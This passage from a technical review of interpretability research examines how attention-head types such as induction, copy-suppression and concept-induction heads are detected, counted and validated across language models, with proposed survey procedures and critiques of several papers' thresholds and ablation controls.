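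*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how to run many more random draws with little compute. Huang measured the effect of removing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a short copying task, chose the five most important heads using half of the examples, and tested them on the other half. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. For these, Huang averaged the effects already measured for single heads instead of running the model again.

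Removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of the random or layer-matched sets lowered it as much. Log-probability is a better measure here than accuracy because it still changes when a model gets nearly every answer right or wrong.

Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where induction heads cannot form. Huang does not claim that the five heads compute induction, and found only weak evidence that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). The method also misses heads that can replace one another. In one of Xu's small models, removing any one of four heads lowered accuracy from 84% to between 60% and 83%, while removing all four lowered it to 15%.

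A control can also be too easy to beat if it excludes heads with moderate scores, since those would make the hardest comparison. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* did this by drawing its random heads only from outside the top 300 by induction score. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) has a better design. It made 120 random draws per seed, each matching the number of selected heads in each layer, and used separate prompts for selecting and testing heads.

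### A procedure for a survey

The following steps combine the safer parts of these methods. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. Write down the definition of the head type, the score and the rule for setting the threshold before looking at the results. Set aside half of the texts for the final count.
2. Score every head on control texts that keep the same distances but remove the pattern, for example by replacing the earlier copy of the current token. With 1,024 heads, the 99th percentile of these scores would let through about ten heads by chance, and the 99.9th about one.
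3. Choose a minimum score that makes sense for the function, such as 0.3 of the head's attention on the target, and require heads to pass both this and the chance threshold.
4. Run the survey on the texts set aside. Estimate the false discovery rate by multiplying the chance pass rate by the number of tests and dividing by the number of heads flagged.
5. Check 50 flagged heads by hand, or all of them if there are fewer, using texts that played no part in the scoring. If 45 out of 50 are correct, precision is probably between 79% and 96%. Check a random sample of unflagged heads too, including some just below the threshold, to estimate how many the detector misses.
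6. Repeat the count with half and double the threshold, at several positions in the text and on a second set of texts.
7. If the survey claims that the model relies on these heads, remove them as a group and compare the effect with at least 100 random groups from the same layers, using log-probability on new prompts.

A survey that follows these steps should publish:

- the total number of heads and the number of tests per head
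- the threshold in plain units, such as a share of attention, and how the researchers chose it
- the number of heads flagged at several thresholds, with every head's score in a file
- the chance pass rate and the estimated number of false positives
- precision and recall from the manual check, with sample sizes and margins of error
- the share of labels that changed with the position or the text
- for ablations, the model's original score and the average, range and number of random draws.

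## Checking whether a flagged head does what its label says

Some errors remain at any threshold because the score measures something other than the function in the label. In the sentence about the cat, a head could put 0.9 of its attention on "sat" but make "sat" less likely to come next. Its prefix-matching score would be as high as a real induction head's, so a stricter threshold would not remove it. Detecting such a head requires a second kind of measurement, which often takes little compute.

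### Attending like an induction head without copying

Olsson and colleagues note that many heads copy without doing induction. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) scored every head of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter language model, separately for prefix matching and copying. A small group of heads in layer 31 and above matched prefixes well. A larger group, mostly in layer 41 and above, copied well. A survey using only one score would therefore list different heads from one using both.

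Some heads attend to the induction target but lower its probability instead of copying it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calls them anti-induction heads, and its strongest example in GPT-2 small is head 7 in layer 10. The paper explains this as one case of a more general behaviour, copy suppression. Ferrando and colleagues describe a copy-suppression head as one that lowers the probability of a token that has already appeared in the text and that the model is confidently predicting. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it stops the model from repeating "love". On repeated random tokens, the model confidently predicts the next token, so the head attends to the earlier copy of that token and lowers its probability. It may do this without matching any prefix itself.

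*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "anti-induction" in a second sense, to mean attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is what the duplicate-token score measures.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, compared a score based on attention alone with a score for the whole head. They wanted to find the training texts that cause an induction head to form, so they estimated how much each text pushed the head's score up or down. Their whole-head score is

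$$f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} r_t \cdot u_{y_t}$$

for $M$ random sequences with repeats. Here $r_t$ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, and $u_{y_t}$ is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. Each term is the amount that the head directly adds to the logit of the token it should copy. If the head adds 2 to the logit of "sat", the odds of "sat" against any token it leaves alone rise about sevenfold. If it subtracts 2, they fall by the same factor, although the attention could be identical in both cases.

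Chen and colleagues then retrained small Pythia models with extra copies of the highest-ranked texts. Texts chosen with the whole-head score strengthened induction more than those chosen with the prefix-matching score. The researchers conclude that the value and output weights carry information that attention does not. This is indirect evidence for a survey, because the experiment compares ways of choosing training data and does not count heads that match prefixes without copying.

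Another of their tests supports the attention score. They followed one head of Pythia 14M through training, using sequences containing A B C, then a gap, then A B. At each stage they removed the head and measured how far the logit of C fell. The size of this drop and the prefix-matching score both increased over the same period, and both changed in the same way when Chen and colleagues removed or repeated influential training texts. But they had picked the head because it was the model's strongest induction head, so the two measures were likely to agree. The result provides little evidence about heads near a threshold or about anti-induction heads.

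A survey can check whether a flagged head copies or suppresses the correct token by computing the head's direct contribution to that token's logit in the same run that gives the prefix-matching score. A positive contribution suggests copying, and a negative one suggests suppression. Subtracting the head's average contribution to all tokens helps, because raising every logit equally does not change the prediction. This measure misses heads that act mainly through later layers, so a survey should ablate a head whose contribution is near zero before removing its label.

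A copying label can also be checked without running the model on any text. Ferrando and colleagues report that Elhage's group proposed counting the positive real eigenvalues of the token table that the OV circuit produces. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to a certain mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture, which is what copying does. The table has billions of entries, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a much smaller matrix, 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small. Like other scores computed from weights, this one is less reliable when the head's input is very different from the raw embeddings.

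### Bloom-filter heads and duplicate-token heads

The "Bloom filter" heads that *The Anxiety of Influence* proposes as a separate type are in early layers and are supposed only to register that a word has occurred before. A Bloom filter stores a set in a row of $m$ bits. Adding an item switches on $k$ of them, and a query returns "present" if all the bits for that item are on. The filter never misses a stored item, but as it fills up, it wrongly reports more and more new items as present. With $n$ items stored, the rate of these errors is about

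$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

The paper used 100 sets of three sentences. In each set, one sentence repeats a word ("doctor" and later "doctor"), one has no repeat, and one replaces the second "doctor" with a synonym such as "physician". The paper defines selectivity as the attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by the attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. Four of GPT-2 small's 144 heads scored above 50, and the next highest scored 2.7. The paper finally accepts three heads, none of which it also identifies as induction or previous-token heads.

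To test the comparison with a Bloom filter, the paper kept the text at 200 tokens and varied the number of different words in it. It then added new words and counted a false positive whenever one gave more than 0.1 of its attention to the earlier words. In the table, L0H5 means head 5 in layer 0, the first layer.

| Head | Selectivity on the test sentences | Selectivity on Wikipedia text | False positives with 5 words | With 20 words | With 180 words | Rank by duplicate-token score |
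|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 146 | 49 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 2 |
| L0H5 | 74 | 54 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1 |
| L1H11 | 53 | 23 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 4 |
| L3H0 | 51 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |

In an earlier version of the experiment, the text grew longer as the number of words increased, and L3H0 closely followed the Bloom-filter formula. When the length was fixed, L3H0 produced false positives at every setting, as did ordinary heads used for comparison. The paper therefore reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends to all earlier text.

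That explanation does not fit the other results well, because a head that spread its attention over all earlier text would have a selectivity near 1, not 51. Heads in GPT-2 often attend to the first token when there is no match. If the first token counts as one of the earlier words, a head that does this would also show 100% false positives, so the test may partly measure where a head attends by default.

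The evidence that L1H11 works like a Bloom filter is also weak. The paper reports a perfect fit to the Bloom filter formula, but the formula has two adjustable values and only two of the five measurements are below 100%, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The fitted values are about 5 bits and 0.86 hash functions, and a real filter can't have less than one hash function. L0H1 and L0H5 do not follow the formula. They make far fewer errors than a 64-bit filter could with 180 items. The experiments do show that these heads attend to repeats precisely, and that L1H11 is more easily drawn to similar words than L0H5 is.

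The three remaining heads rank first, second and fourth among GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads, and the paper acknowledges that they were already known as such. It argues that they are more general, because Wang's group had identified duplicate-token heads only on repeated names. On other repeated words and random tokens, the three heads had a generalization index of 0.70, against 0.49 for the other heads in the top 15 by duplicate-token score. But this compares the strongest duplicate-token heads with weaker ones, so the gap may reflect strength rather than a different function. All three are duplicate-token heads under the usual definition, which is not limited to names.

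If these heads mainly signalled repetition, removing them should harm predictions most in sentences with repeats. For the four original candidates, the result depended on the removal method. Setting their outputs to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 14.3% in sentences with repeats and left it almost unchanged in those without. Replacing their outputs with their averages raised it by 9.3% with repeats and 13.0% without. The paper prefers the second method and concludes that the heads do more than signal repetition.

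Running the existing duplicate-token detector before naming a new type would have shown the overlap with little extra work. Showing that a head tests for membership also requires looking at its output. If the head marks whether a token has occurred before, its output should be similar for all repeated tokens and different for new ones, whereas if it passes on the token's identity, its output should be different for each token. The paper measures attention and the effects of ablation but does not make this comparison.

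### Induction on meaning or sound

Scores based on exact token matches can also miss heads that perform a function. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to repeat the word, an ordinary induction head attends to "w", the next token to copy. A concept induction head attends to "wing", because models tend to store the meaning of a word at its last token. The usual test can miss concept induction heads because it scores attention to the next token to copy and uses random sequences, which contain few real words.

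Feucht and colleagues looked for these heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the following procedure:

1. Write a random sequence followed by a name of several tokens. Then repeat the random sequence and add the first token of the name.
2. Make a second prompt with a different first half, so that there is no longer a name to copy.
3. Run the second prompt, but replace one head's output at the last random token with its output from the first prompt.
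4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the name's second token.

The second token of the name comes two places after the position where the replacement happens, so a head that makes it more likely is probably carrying more than the next token. For comparison, heads were also scored for promoting the next token of a random sequence. The two rankings had few top heads in common, and the scores were uncorrelated. Some heads also promoted random tokens two places ahead, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

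Removing the concept heads from Llama-2-7b made it worse at continuing lists of translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the token heads were removed instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense but still did the other tasks. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. The division was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, and in all models it was weaker for single-token words, where the next token is also the word's last.

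A survey can look for concept heads with little compute by repeating names that span several tokens and measuring attention to the first and last token of each name. Feucht and colleagues weight the attention by the size of the vector at each position, which reduces the influence of attention sinks. This is a useful but rough screen, since attention to the last token had a correlation of only 0.44 with the concept-copying score in Llama-2-7b.

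Concept heads differ from ordinary induction heads in what they copy, while another group of heads differs only in how it matches. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to find a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to rhyme. When a line of a poem ended in "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". They broke down the attention score and the head's output into contributions from interpretable features. The QK circuit linked an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a line break that had followed an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then promoted another line break, as a literal induction head would.

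Other heads in the same model match opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", words across languages, or the first items of two lists. The rhyming head also does some literal induction, so a standard detector would probably give it a low score rather than zero. A survey that used this score to measure the head's induction would still miss most of what the head does.

A researcher has to guess the relation in advance to write a prompt that tests for fuzzy matching, so no single prompt can reveal every kind. It is better to start by listing the heads that copy according to their weights but fail the prefix-matching test, and then read a few dozen texts where each head attends most strongly. Many of these heads will be copying heads of other kinds. The rhyming head should pass the OV check, because it copies normally once it has attended. Concept heads might fail it, because their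 output represents a meaning and need not resemble the tokens they attend to.

Heads with the same label can behave differently, even when they all match exact tokens. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times and examined induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One mainly attended to the most recent copy, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When the words in the third copy were scrambled, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. A survey meant to capture these differences should report the attention to each copy separately.

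### Passing ablation and decoding tests but failing in a new setting

A head can pass tests that go well beyond attention and still have the wrong label. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that a head performs a role:

- **Necessity:** removing the head harms the task.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output.
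- **Repair:** after removing the head, putting back its original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the head's output to another prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation.

Quirke studied versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each task, Quirke removed heads one at a time and kept the five whose removal harmed that task most relative to the others. In Qwen, removing the five heads for clock times lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on clock-time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other task. The first of these heads, L0H0, looks like a good candidate for a "time arithmetic" label. Restoring its output while the model processed the question reversed 82% of the damage from removing it.

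Quirke then moved this head's output from a question about adding hours to one about subtracting them. If the head carried the instruction to add, the answer to the addition question should have become more likely. Its log-probability rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control that moved the output between questions with the same operation. Even impossible answers became more likely. The head's output seems to carry general information about the source question, not the choice of addition.

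Other heads with almost complete repair had little or no effect on the answer in the transfer test:

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired at the question | Change in log-probability of the first question's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

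None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests, but the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task. The method may also have been unable to detect a successful transfer in these heads. Inserting a known function vector into a Qwen prompt raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, the method could override an instruction in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive. Quirke therefore does not claim that no heads carry a reusable computation.

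Feucht and colleagues did transfer a different function successfully. They moved the outputs of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word. The model often gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the Japanese word's meaning. The results support separate labels for the two groups, although the top-scoring concept head in each of the two Llama models is also the top function-vector head. The results do not show that each of the 80 heads could carry a word's meaning alone.

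A failed transfer refutes only a strong label. A head might help a model read times without choosing between addition and subtraction, and "needed for questions about clock times" would still describe it correctly. For the claim that the head selects addition, the safeguard that takes the least compute is Quirke's same-operation control, which needs one extra run for each pair of prompts. If that control changes the answer as much as the real transfer does, researchers should drop the stronger label.

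Even a label that names only a task needs a check on other tasks. Qwen's head L23H12 ranked first in a log-probability screen for arithmetic. Quirke then looked at the model's actual answers and found that removing the head spoiled about 9% of the arithmetic answers but did slightly more damage to another task, mostly questions about clock times. Checking actual answers on a few other tasks would have been enough to rule out the label "arithmetic head".

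## Comparing induction heads across models

Researchers have found induction heads in almost every model with at least two layers that they have searched. Their results are much less consistent on how many there are, which layers they are in, and whether larger models have more of them.

### Depth and size

Olsson and colleagues searched for induction heads in 34 models they had trained. Most were small, with one to six layers of 12 heads each, and some of these had no MLPs. Six were larger, ranging from 4 layers and 32 heads to 40 layers and 1,600 heads (13 billion parameters). All the standard models with more than one layer formed induction heads, and the larger ones did so during the same short part of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The results are not fully independent, because models that shared a dataset also saw its texts in the same order.

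The depth of the induction heads varied with model size. In small models without MLPs, they formed in the last layer. In five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of them formed in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the network.

Olsson and colleagues plotted scores instead of reporting the number of induction heads in each model, and the heads would be hard to count from the plots. For each of the larger models, the plots highlight only 100 heads, chosen with a bias towards high prefix-matching scores. The scores also separate less sharply in the larger models than in the small ones, so any count would depend more on the threshold.

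Even high-scoring heads differ from one another. In the 40-layer model, a head in layer 21 that copies text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. A head in layer 7 that links words to their translations scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, so a detector that required 0.5 on both would miss it. The translation head is also much earlier in the network than Luger and colleagues' work on Claude Haiku 3.5 would suggest, since the fuzzier forms of induction in that model were in later layers.

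Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* was the first wide survey of other people's models. It scored the heads of about 40 open models for prefix matching on repeated random tokens, and shows the results as one heatmap per model, with a column for each layer and a row for each head. A bright column means that a layer has several induction heads, while an isolated bright cell is a single one. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

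The mosaic has an advantage over most later comparisons because it uses the same kind of test for every model. But it has no threshold, so the number of induction heads a reader counts depends on how bright they think a cell must be. It also measures only attention, so it cannot distinguish copying heads from anti-induction heads.

Later searches found induction heads at various depths. Tom Lieberum, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, reported that they mostly start around the middle of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo (an open model family from EleutherAI), with one example in layer 21 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Yin and Steinhardt found them mainly in the early-middle layers of their 12 models, with function-vector heads slightly deeper. The prefix-matching heads of OPT-66B also start near the middle, at layer 31 of 64. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* found that only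 a small set of that model's 4,608 heads scored well on both prefix matching and copying.

In a two-layer model, an induction head has to be in the last layer because it needs the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Deeper models can have induction heads further from the end, where later layers can still use their output. This probably explains the shift away from the last layer, but there is no clear trend as models get larger still. OPT-66B is five times the size of Olsson and colleagues' largest model, yet its prefix-matching heads begin at about the point where most of the smaller model's induction heads have already appeared.

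Two models can also have induction heads that work differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Their own models could not do this because they do not add positional information to the residual stream. A prefix-matching score does not distinguish the two kinds, so similar scores in two models do not mean that the models use the same circuit.

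### Does grouped-query attention concentrate induction?

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has $h$ heads and $n_{kv}$ shared sets, each set serves $r = h/n_{kv}$ heads, and head $i$ (counting from 0) computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}$$

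Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads and four shared sets of keys and values, so heads 0 to 6 use the first set, heads 7 to 13 the second, and so on. Heads that share a set have different queries but read the same value vector from any token they attend to.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that grouped-query attention concentrates induction in fewer heads. The study compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Each test sequence was random, except that a token A was followed by B and then appeared again at the end. Using 200 of these sequences, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, most important first, until the model had lost 80% of its ability to predict B. This took 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only 2, 6 and 6 in the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

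The Pythia and Qwen2.5 numbers may not be in the same units. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to key–value sharing, since removing a shared key–value head disrupts every head that uses it. If each removal in Qwen2.5 worked this way, six removals could disable up to 36 heads in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B model, which is more than were removed from Pythia. Only the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with at most 14 heads disabled, would still look more concentrated than Pythia. A fair comparison would remove the output of one query head at a time and leave the shared keys and values unchanged.

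Even with consistent units, comparing two model families cannot isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. The six models provide only one contrast between architectures, and any other difference between Pythia and Qwen2.5 could explain the result equally well. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that settling the question would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. Xu's results also suggest that induction is not always spread across many heads in models with standard attention. Xu's circuits range from 3 to 11 heads, with one Pythia model at each end of that range.

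On the same sequences, Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model, predicted B much worse than random guessing would, and removing up to 20 heads made no meaningful difference. Venkatesh concludes that the model has no functional induction heads. But its best head scored 0.67, and the description of the method suggests that this score is the share of attention on the right target. If so, the model has a head that at least attends like an induction head, and the test may not have revealed its effect on the prediction.

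Olsson and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on a different change to the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This gives a head direct access to the previous token, so it can match a prefix without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change became much better at using context, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models improved earlier in training. The models were otherwise the same size and had the same training as the ordinary ones. The change in keys is therefore a much more convincing explanation for the difference than grouped-query attention is for the gap between Pythia and Qwen2.5.

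### Five induction heads in one layer

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, saves memory in another way. Each layer compresses a token's vector into a shorter one, and every head computes its own keys and values from that shorter vector. The layer handles position information separately.

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters and 192 heads in 24 layers. They detected five induction heads, all in layer 12 (counting from 0). They contrast this with standard attention, for which Olsson and colleagues reported induction heads in several layers, and suggest that the shared compression makes it more efficient for the heads to work in one layer.

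Induction heads can also gather in one layer in models without latent attention, as they did in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models. The proposed explanation is also incomplete, because every layer has its own compression and nothing obvious prevents an induction head from forming in layer 11 or 13. S and colleagues trained no matching model with standard attention, and the heads might have formed in a different layer in a second run of the same design.

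The five scores are low, between 0.19 and 0.25, whereas the strongest previous-token head in the same model scored 0.97. The test may partly explain this. S and colleagues fine-tuned the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and measured attention on 50 passages of 64 tokens from the same source. Many of the repeated tokens in such stories are common words like "the", which are often followed by a different word the second time. A true induction head might therefore score much higher on a repeated sequence of random tokens.

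The induction scores are low, but no other layer has comparable scores, so the clustering is not an accident of the threshold. S and colleagues describe their study as an initial data point, which is fair for a result from one small model.

### Twelve heads with four ancestors

The way a model acquires its layers can also affect where its induction heads are. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three designs at the scale of a 3-billion-parameter model:

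- The dense model had 36 separate layers from the start.
- The grown model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle four until it had 36. The copies then trained independently.
- The looped model had 28 separate layers and ran eight of them twice, so each text still passed through 36.

Each model has 576 heads, counting a head that runs twice as two. Kapl and colleagues scored the heads for induction on 1,000 sequences, each consisting of 50 random tokens written twice, and took the top 2%, rounded up to 12. They then traced the grown model's 12 heads back through the duplications and found that all of them came from four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of those four, both in the third layer, were already strong induction heads before the model first grew, and ten of the final 12 came from them.

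Ten of the top 12 induction heads in the final model descend from just two heads in the original model, far more overlap than chance would produce. The original model had 64 heads, and each has nine descendants in the final model, counting itself. Twelve heads picked at random would trace back to about 11 ancestors. But descent from a strong induction head does not guarantee a high rank. Of the two main ancestors' 18 descendants, eight are outside the top 12, including one of the ancestors itself.

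In the grown model, strong heads recur at the same head number in layers that are a multiple of four apart, from the early layers into the later ones. The looped model has a similar repetition across the two passes through its shared layers. The dense model has no comparable pattern. Kapl and colleagues trained all three on the same text in the same order, which makes the comparison more direct than one between separate model families, but they trained each design only once.

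Growing a model also makes its induction head count harder to interpret. A survey of the grown model would list 12 induction heads, but many are copies, and the model learned the function far fewer than 12 times. The copies may have changed since they separated, so they can't be treated as exact duplicates. For the looped model, the count depends on whether a head that runs twice is counted as one induction head or two.

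### Why counts do not compare across papers

The table includes models of similar size, but the numbers in the fifth column come from different definitions.

| Source | Models | Total heads | Which heads count | Number | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 34, up to 13B | up to 1,600 | no fixed cutoff | no totals | last layer in small attention-only models, mostly first half in the deepest |
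| Nanda | about 40 open models | varies | no fixed cutoff | no totals | shown in heatmaps |
| *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* | OPT-66B | 4,608 | high prefix-matching and copying scores | "a small set" | prefix matching from layer 31 of 64 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12, from 70M to 7B | 48 to 1,200 | top 2% of the model | about 1 to 24 | early-middle |
| *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* | 0.13B, 0.5B, 1B | 144, 480, 720 | best head in each layer, if its score is positive | 3, 7, 12 | strongest in the middle |
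| Venkatesh | Pythia 1.4B, 6.9B | 384, 1,024 | removals needed for 80% damage | 22, 28 | – |
| Venkatesh | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B | 336, 336, 784 | removals needed for 80% damage | 2, 6, 6 | – |
| S and colleagues | one model, 114M | 192 | high attention scores on children's stories | 5 | all in layer 12 |
| Kapl and colleagues | grown model, 3B | 576 | top 2% of the model | 12 | repeated every four layers |

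Under the top-2% rule, the number of heads selected depends only on how many heads the model has. Yin and Steinhardt took it from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) because they needed to separate the heads of interest from a long tail of heads that perform neither function. The rule selects about eight of the 384 heads in Pythia 410M and about three of the 128 in Pythia 1B. This difference is not evidence that induction heads become rarer as Pythia grows.

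*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* applies the 2% rule to each layer separately, with a minimum of one head. Its models have 12, 16 or 24 heads per layer, and 2% of 24 is less than one, so the rule selects one head from each layer. Its counts of 3, 7 and 12 are the numbers of selected heads with a score above zero. These counts therefore cannot exceed the number of layers, and they omit any second induction head in a layer.

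The scores from the latent-attention model show how much the rule matters. Its five highest are 0.250, 0.240, 0.204, 0.202 and 0.194, all in the same layer. The same measurements give different counts under different rules:

- S and colleagues count five induction heads.
- The top 2% of 192 heads, rounded up, is four.
- Taking the best head in each layer leaves one from layer 12, plus any weaker heads from other layers with positive scores.
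- A cutoff of 0.3 leaves none.

A cutoff of 0.3 would not be unusually strict. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* calls the prefix-matching scores of three heads in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) relatively high, though the lowest is 0.31. The heads that Olsson and colleagues chose as examples scored between 0.75 and 0.94. Papers therefore differ widely in which scores they treat as high, even when they use repeated random tokens.

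Shares and counts can also change in opposite directions. Venkatesh describes induction in Pythia as more distributed at larger scale, because the number of heads removed rises from 22 to 28. But the larger model has 1,024 heads, compared with 384 in the smaller one, so the share falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. Both descriptions are correct, and a survey should report both figures.

None of these results shows how the number of induction heads changes with model size. Measuring that would require running several models from one family, trained on the same data, on a single input and applying an absolute cutoff to both attention and copying. Nanda's mosaic uses a common input, and the Pythia models share training data, so most of what such a survey needs already exists.

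### Does more induction mean better in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues measured how well models use context by the drop in prediction error from the 50th to the 500th token. The drop was about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms) in every model with more than one layer, from tiny ones to the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better throughout, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. Any extra induction heads they had did not increase the later drop, although the same drop is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting error.

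*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports an attempt to strengthen induction during training by adding short copying exercises to natural text. The study compared natural text alone with three mixtures, using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a run of 20 random tokens followed by the same run. The first mixture repeated the run in its original order, the second reversed it, and the third used one order or the other at random. At the start of training, an exercise preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All four versions of each model had the same number of training steps.

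In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier and slightly increased their number. At 0.13 billion parameters, the model trained on the best mixture had five heads with positive scores, compared with three for the model trained on natural text. At 0.5 billion, the counts were eight and seven. Few-shot performance hardly changed. The 0.5-billion-parameter models averaged 23.9 with the best mixture and 23.6 with natural text on 14 standard benchmarks, and results were also comparable on simple tasks such as capitalising a word.

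The results at 1 billion parameters, the largest size, fit the paper's summary less well. According to the summary, the exercises reliably increase induction activity without consistently improving few-shot learning. But at this size, the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks in induction score, and it had 12 heads with positive scores, compared with 6 for the mixture with exercises in the original order. The natural-text model was also clearly the best on the simple tasks. The model with more induction therefore also learned better from examples, as one would expect if induction helped.

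The exercises also replaced some natural text, and every model trained on a mixture predicted ordinary text worse than the natural-text model did. At 0.13 billion parameters, perplexity was 21.8 with natural text and about 26 with the exercises. At 1 billion, the gap was smaller, with perplexities of 14.1 and 14.9. As the paper partly acknowledges, this poorer prediction could have cancelled out a benefit from stronger induction. The results for the smaller models are good evidence against adding copying exercises to the training data, but weaker evidence that induction heads make no difference.

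The paper also removed the best induction head in each layer and compared the drop in average score on the simple tasks with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

At 1 billion parameters, removing the induction heads lowered the score by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 8.7% to 14.5% in the others. The paper concludes that natural text produces induction heads that the model relies on more, while the exercises produce redundant ones. After subtracting the effect of removing random heads, the drops are 15.5% for natural text and 13.6% for the reversed exercises, a small difference. At 0.13 billion parameters, removing random heads from the natural-text model raised its score by 17%, so chance variation in this test can be nearly as large as the measured effects.

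In Kapl and colleagues' experiments, the grown model finished training with stronger induction heads than the dense one. Its predictions also improved more over the course of a text, and it scored about 7 percentage points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when given eight examples. The looped model's predictions also improved more over a text than the dense model's, but its induction scores ended close to the dense model's. Higher induction scores are therefore not necessary for better use of context.

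Ablation showed clearer differences between the models than induction scores did. Kapl and colleagues removed up to 20% of heads in order of induction score, sparing the top function-vector heads. When they removed the larger shares, few-shot performance and the improvement in prediction over the course of a text fell further in the grown and looped models than in the dense one. In all three models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance. The looped model relied more on its induction heads than the dense model did, even though their induction scores were similar.

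## Surveying heads without a fixed list of types

A detector can find only functions that somebody has already named. To look for other functions, researchers rank heads by a general property, such as how much their output varies, then study the top-ranked heads. They also go through a model head by head and describe what each one seems to do.

### Ranking heads by how much their output varies

A first-token head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text, while an induction head adds a different vector for each token it copies. Xu ranks heads by this difference. The method runs the model on many texts, records a head's output at the position where the model must answer, and stacks the outputs into a matrix with one row per text. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the outputs extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The score is

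$$PR = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

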